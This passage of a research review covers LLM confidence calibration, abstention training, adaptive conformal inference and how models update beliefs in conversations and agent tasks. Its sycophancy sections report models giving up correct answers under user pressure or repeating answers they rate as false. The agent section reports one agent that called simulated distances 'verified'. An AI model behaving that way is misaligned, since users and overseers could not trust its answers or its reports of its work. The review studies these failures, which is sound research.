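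*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) describes a way to calibrate a model's confidence without knowing the right answers. The model answers each question twice, and the method records only whether the two answers agree. A single agreement is weak evidence, but records from hundreds of questions show how often answers of a given kind repeat. The method predicts that rate from the first answer alone and uses it as the confidence. Across nine reasoning models and five tasks without distribution shift, this reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.197 to 0.083.

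The guarantee for this method covers how much a model's answers agree, not whether they are true. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the method will assign that answer high confidence. How well agreement predicts correctness depends on the model and the questions. It worked well for Zollo and colleagues, but another group got very poor results when they used it to train a 3-billion-parameter model.

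*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) describes SECL, a system that adjusts a model's weights while the model is in use. When SECL detects a change in the kind of question, it asks an unmodified copy of the model whether each new answer is correct, and compares the reply with replies about alternative answers. It then adjusts a small number of weights to move the stated confidence toward the result of that comparison. On a stream of 2,000 questions from four sources, the expected calibration error (ECE) of four small models fell from 0.170–0.256 to 0.050–0.110.

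SECL trains during use without being given the right answers, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes. Its accuracy stayed within a percentage point of where it started. On three of the four models the AUROC fell, in one case from 0.600 to 0.521, which would have made it harder for an abstention rule to find the wrong answers. Training a model on its own output can also make it more overconfident. When the researchers replaced the copy's judgments with agreement among ten answers, the ECE of one model rose from 0.170 to 0.432.

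Methods that read confidence from a network's internal activity have had mixed results when applied across different kinds of questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separate calibrator that was trained on math problems and also worked on factual questions. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit from moving its signals between factual recall, logic and math.

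### Training a model to say "I don't know"

A developer can train the model to say when it doesn't know, instead of relying on a numerical measure of its confidence. But ordinary fine-tuning tends to teach the model to answer every question, including those about facts it never learned.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a training method that first measures what a model knows. The method runs each training question five times through the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and counts the correct answers. Training then gives more weight to questions the model already answers well. If all five answers are wrong, the training example ends with a special marker for "I don't know". The trained model still answers every question, but adds the marker when its answer is likely to be wrong.

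The paper compares this with R-Tuning, an earlier method that sorts the training questions into known and unknown. Its published rates imply the following shares of answers with the marker.

| Questions | Wrong answers marked, new method | Wrong answers marked, R-Tuning | Right answers marked, new method | Right answers marked, R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 56% | 90% | 11% | 50% |
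| Medicine | 51% | 90% | 22% | 75% |
| Science | 22% | 74% | 4% | 44% |

The new method puts warnings on far fewer right answers, but it also misses more wrong ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm mistakes and abstentions each do. In medicine, however, R-Tuning's markers give little information about which answers are wrong, since 83% of the answers it marked were wrong, compared with 80% of all its medical answers.

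The new behavior carried over to two sets of questions outside the training data, where the model marked just over half its wrong answers and fewer than a fifth of its right ones. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points on the three sets in the table.

Trained abstention reduces the rate of unmarked mistakes, but they still accumulate. On the science questions, about 29% of all answers were wrong and had no warning marker. At that rate, a million answers would include about 290,000 unmarked mistakes.

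### Restoring the error rate with feedback

If someone reports whether each answer was right, a simple rule can control the long-run error rate without changing the model's weights. The rule builds on conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The designer picks a target, such as leaving out the right answer 1% of the time, and uses past questions with known answers to decide how large the sets must be. Conformal prediction guarantees this rate only if new questions resemble the old ones.

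When the questions used to set a threshold differ from those a model is tested on, the result can be too many misses or a useless system. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used a related method to decide when a model should answer. A Llama model answered 69.5% of a set of science questions when the threshold was fitted to that set, but 28.8% when the threshold came from a different exam. Two other models answered none of the questions with the threshold from the different exam.

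Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a remedy in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Let α be the target miss rate, and let αₜ be the rate that the system aims for in round t. After each round,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises αₜ slightly, so the sets slowly shrink again.

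If αₜ falls below 0, the system names every possible answer and can't miss. If it rises above 1, the system names none and must miss. The rule therefore keeps αₜ between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the total change in αₜ equals γ times the difference between the target number of misses and the actual number. Since the total change is limited, so is that difference:

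$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma\,T}.$$

The proof makes no assumption about where the questions come from, so the limit holds under any shift, even against an adversary. If α and α₁ are both 1% and γ is 0.005, the number of misses in a million rounds will be within 199 of 10,000. By the same argument, the number of misses is never more than three above the target, however long the system runs.

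The system achieves this by sometimes naming every possible answer, which for a language model amounts to saying "I don't know". After three misses in a row at the start, αₜ is below zero, and the system has to name every answer for about the next 97 rounds. A larger γ makes the system react faster to a shift, but it also makes the set sizes less stable.

How often the system can give a useful answer therefore still depends on the model's confidence. The model that always states 99% and is right 90% of the time gives no sign of which answers are wrong. To make only 10,000 mistakes in a million questions, it would have to answer about 100,000 and abstain on the rest. The model that states either 99% or 54% could answer about 804,000 with the same number of mistakes.

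The rule also works only if someone checks the answers the system commits to, but many users of language models never report mistakes. It controls only the average error rate, so if 1% of the questions were about one rare disease, the system could get every one of them wrong and still meet its target.

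## Whether language models give up a wrong answer when shown evidence

A language model with fixed weights can still change its answer within a conversation, because each reply depends on all the text so far, including the model's own earlier replies. So we can ask how much evidence a model needs before it drops a wrong answer, as with the pump operator. The results vary with the kind of evidence. Models often give up an answer too easily when someone contradicts it, but they can be slow to abandon an error they have already built on.

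### How many examples it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured the flip point of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, including some that a psychopath would agree with. Its answers don't normally fit such a persona. They added up to 128 example answers that fit the persona to the context, then recorded the probability that the model's next answer would fit it too.

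For each of five personas, this probability rose slowly, then suddenly, and then leveled off. After N examples, the log-odds in favor of the persona were close to

$$b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where b is the starting log-odds (negative for an unlikely persona), γ is the evidence in the first example, and α measures how quickly further examples lose weight. The model flips when the log-odds reach zero, which happens after

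$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

examples. If α were zero, this would be the pump operator's rule, the initial log-odds divided by the evidence per observation. But α is above zero, so the model updates more slowly than plain Bayes.

Suppose the first example carries 0.46 nats of evidence and α is 0.5. A model that starts with a credence of 1% in the persona flips after 100 examples, where plain Bayes needs 10. If it starts at one in 10,000, it flips after 400 examples instead of 20. The delay grows with the square of the log-odds, which is faster than under plain Bayes but far slower than growth in proportion to the odds themselves.

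The predicted and observed flip points had a correlation of 0.97. The researchers estimated b from the model's behavior, so the correlation doesn't show that a separate measurement of confidence would predict the flip. But they also shifted the starting log-odds directly, by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, and the formula predicted the flip points for vector sizes that weren't used to fit it. The experiment also concerns imitation, so a model that begins to answer like a psychopath may not have changed any of its beliefs.

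### Data with a known right answer

Coin flips allow an exact comparison with Bayes' rule. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and measured the probability each model gave to heads on the next flip. They compared it with a Bayesian forecast that starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters, frequently overshot toward 0 or 100%.

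Models also overreacted to new evidence when choosing biochemical experiments. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports that every model tested inferred more from new data than a rational agent would, and that the first batch of results seemed to replace most of the model's prior belief.

Models also deviate from Bayesian updating in ways other than updating too much or too little. A Bayesian reaches the same credence whatever the order of the evidence. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less likely to convict when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that changes in models' log-odds match the correct changes less closely as a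 game goes on.

Despite these failures, current models can update correctly when the hypotheses and probabilities are explicit, though in most conversations they aren't. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gave models invented protein families, the chance of each test result for each family, and a series of results. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact credences and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When able to run code, they could also approximate credences that have no exact formula.

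A program can also add up the evidence for the model. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system that keeps a running total of log-odds. When asked directly for the weight of each piece of evidence, the model gave inflated numbers, often with the wrong sign. The system worked better when the model scored how well the evidence fit each outcome, from 0 to 10, and the program added 0.5 to both scores and took the logarithm of their ratio. This method prevents any single item from shifting the total by more than about 3 nats.

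### Contrary advice and the model's own answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested how a model responds to one contrary opinion in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, and calculated its initial confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two answers. They then told it that another language model, which they had invented, had picked the other latitude and had an accuracy of between 50% and 100%, and asked for a final answer. In half the trials they hid Gemma's first answer from it, which can't be done with a human subject.

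Advice from a source with accuracy a carries ln(a/(1 − a)) nats of evidence, so a Bayesian should switch answers only if its initial confidence is below a. The table compares this threshold with the initial confidence at which the model switched half the time when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Evidence in the advice (nats) | Confidence at which a Bayesian switches | Confidence at which the model switched | Evidence that would justify the model's threshold (nats) |
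|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 77% | 1.2 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 60% | 92% | 2.4 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 70% | 96% | 3.2 |

Advice from a source that is right half the time carries no information about a question with two options. Yet when such advice opposed an answer the model held with 77% confidence, the model changed its answer in about half of cases. Some of these changes are noise, since the model also changed some answers when it received no advice. But opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would on average, while supporting advice moved it 1.1 times as far.

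Showing the model its first answer made it less likely to change that answer. After opposing advice, it switched 85% of the time when the answer was hidden, but only 39% of the time when the answer was visible. With no advice, a visible answer raised the model's confidence to about 21 percentage points above the Bayesian level, although its own answer is not new evidence.

Simple copying doesn't explain this. In an easier task, the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 75% of the time, compared with 9% when they showed it its real answer. The model also stopped favoring the visible answer when they told it that the answer came from a different language model. GPT-4o and o1-preview favored their own answers in the same way. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards.

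The two errors can offset each other. When the model saw both its own answer and opposing advice, its average confidence was only about 9 points above the Bayesian level, so a test of this condition alone would make the model look almost rational. When its own answer was hidden, its average confidence was 30 points below the Bayesian level.

### Compliance or a change of mind?

The main objection to all such experiments is that a model may change its answer without revising any belief, because it has learned to agree with people. Researchers call excessive agreement with a user sycophancy and trace it partly to preference training, because people tend to rate answers higher when they agree with them. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy fully explains their results, because a sycophantic model should overweight supporting advice as well as opposing advice.

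Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, separate the two explanations by changing who makes a claim and who sees the answer. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude 5 models (Sonnet and Opus) on exam questions that the models had answered correctly, adding a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. The models followed this claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually chose the source's answer.

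In another test, the researchers told the model either that the user would see its answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim was about equally persuasive in both conditions. This is evidence that the model wasn't deliberately trying to please the user, although a habit of agreeing learned in training might persist even when the user won't see the answer. Models followed an unsupported claim a little more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

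Shapira and colleagues conclude that when models defer to users, they are mostly updating in the ordinary way but giving an unsupported assertion too much weight. This fits earlier studies of "knowledge conflict", in which models accepted convincing documents that contradicted what they had learned in training.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares how models respond to unsupported pressure and to real evidence. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked if the model was sure. When the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right answer, sometimes worded as the user's own opinion.

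| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The two Llama models gave up right answers without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. But if the models changed their answers only to comply with the user, presenting the note as the user's opinion should have made it more persuasive. Instead, it made the note less persuasive for all four models.

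The strongest evidence for compliance comes from a smaller study, *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), in which a user contradicted Qwen2.5-7B and suggested a wrong answer. Tran then asked the model whether its latest answer was true. When the model had switched from a right answer to the wrong suggestion, the probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average, so it was repeating an answer that it rated as almost certainly false. Tran describes this as a response to contradiction, but compliance would produce the same result. Tran computed the measure for only one model and 200 questions, so the result may not hold for larger models.

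Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist evidence. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to keep its correct answers on a fact-checking task. The trained model gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its errors about 50 points less often when shown evidence. Shapira and colleagues see the same pattern across models. Claude Opus 5 adopted suggestions from the user 21% of the time and from a credible source 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of these suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had gotten wrong, so Opus 5 rejected many useful corrections.

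### Early mistakes in conversations

People often explain what they want a little at a time, and a model may guess the missing details. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) report what happens when later messages contradict the guess. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. A model that answers immediately gives three hours. A later message adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the right answer five hours.

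A new requirement like this rules out the earlier answer, so a Bayesian would drop that answer at once, however confident it had been. But across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was 39% lower on average when the model received an instruction in pieces than when it received the whole instruction at once. Even splitting an instruction into two pieces lowered performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. The models tended to propose full solutions too early and then rely on them too heavily.

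Repeating the instructions helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on four of the tasks when it received all the instructions in one message, and 59.1% when it received them piece by piece. Adding a final message that restated all the pieces raised the second score to 76.6%. This final message contained the same information as the single message, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, which was still in the context.

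Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the problem is a gap between what the user means and what the model takes the user to mean, rather than a loss of ability. They report that a method for closing this gap recovers much of the lost performance. They may well be right about the cause, but a model that misreads the user's intent still fails to correct its reading when the missing details arrive.

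Clearing the conversation removes errors of this kind, but not errors that come from the model's training. Tran collected 81 trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice in a row. Asking up to three more times fixed two of the answers, and starting a new chat fixed none. When given the option to abstain, the model abstained on 94% of these questions but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly, so the option didn't separate right answers from wrong ones very well. Telling the model the right answer fixed 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording.

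Most of this persistence isn't overconfidence. Repeating a question provides no evidence, so a Bayesian wouldn't change its answer either. "I think that's wrong" is evidence against the current answer but doesn't favor any particular alternative. If a model has 60% credence in a wrong name and spreads the other 40% evenly over 100 names, ruling out the first name raises each of the others to only 1%. One message containing the right answer was usually enough to correct the model, so its resistance was low. But a message containing a plausible wrong answer also made it abandon many right answers.

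### Agents that repeat what has just failed

An AI agent acts through software tools, and its context usually records each action and its result. An error message should make the agent less likely to repeat the action that failed. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) found the reverse in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Among four possible actions, the average probability of the one that had just failed rose from 6% to 54%, an increase of about 2.9 nats in log-odds.

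To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgment that didn't mention success or failure. This still produced 83% of the effect, so most of the harm comes from having the text of the action in the context, where the model tends to copy it. In the program-repair task, the error messages pushed the models away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was stronger.

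If each failure makes a learner more likely to repeat the failed action, more evidence makes the problem worse, and the learner can make unlimited mistakes without extreme confidence. Gumaan found that after a single failure, the model's most likely next action was an exact repeat in only 19% of cases, so most agents wouldn't get stuck immediately. The copying effect also weakened as models got larger.

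Telling the model not to repeat the action didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt multiplied exact repeats by 2.6, because it restored the context that had produced the failure. Replacing the action's text with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped exact repeats.

Agents on longer tasks can fail to use evidence even when they notice it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that in 68 of the failed runs it examined (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before its effects became visible. Agents acted on this evidence in seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. The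 sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover.

An agent that designs its own tests can also protect a false hypothesis by choosing tests that are unlikely to refute it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines the tendency of models searching for a hidden rule to try examples that would confirm their current guess instead of ones that could refute it. Fine-tuning reduced this tendency and made the models more successful at finding the rule. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents in a similar task often committed to their first hypothesis and interpreted new evidence as support for it, like the believers in Rabin and Schrag's model. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that models can often fix an error once someone points out where it is, so an outside check may help.

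### Does confidence predict the delay?

In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the model's confidence in its answer predicted well whether it would switch. Below a certain level of confidence, the model nearly always followed opposing advice, and as confidence rose above that level, it quickly became resistant. The researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities of the two answers rather than asking the model to state it.

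Stated confidence seems less useful. Tran compared it with other measures in the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its answers were no less accurate, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose. So a drop in stated confidence didn't mean that the model was about to give up its answer. A third measure, read from the network's internal activity, rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one. This measure seemed to track whether an answer would last rather than whether it was true, but the result didn't hold up on new questions for four of the other models.

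Reasoning moves a model's stated confidence in the right direction, but only slightly. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose confidence on unfamiliar questions rose during reasoning by an average of 5.0 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. For a model that starts at 80%, a 3.6-point drop corresponds to only about 0.2 nats of evidence.

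*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a research agent that records its credence in each hypothesis before and after testing. No hypothesis that started above 70% fell below 50%. The evidence ended up supporting all of these hypotheses, so the agent may have been right rather than too slow to update.
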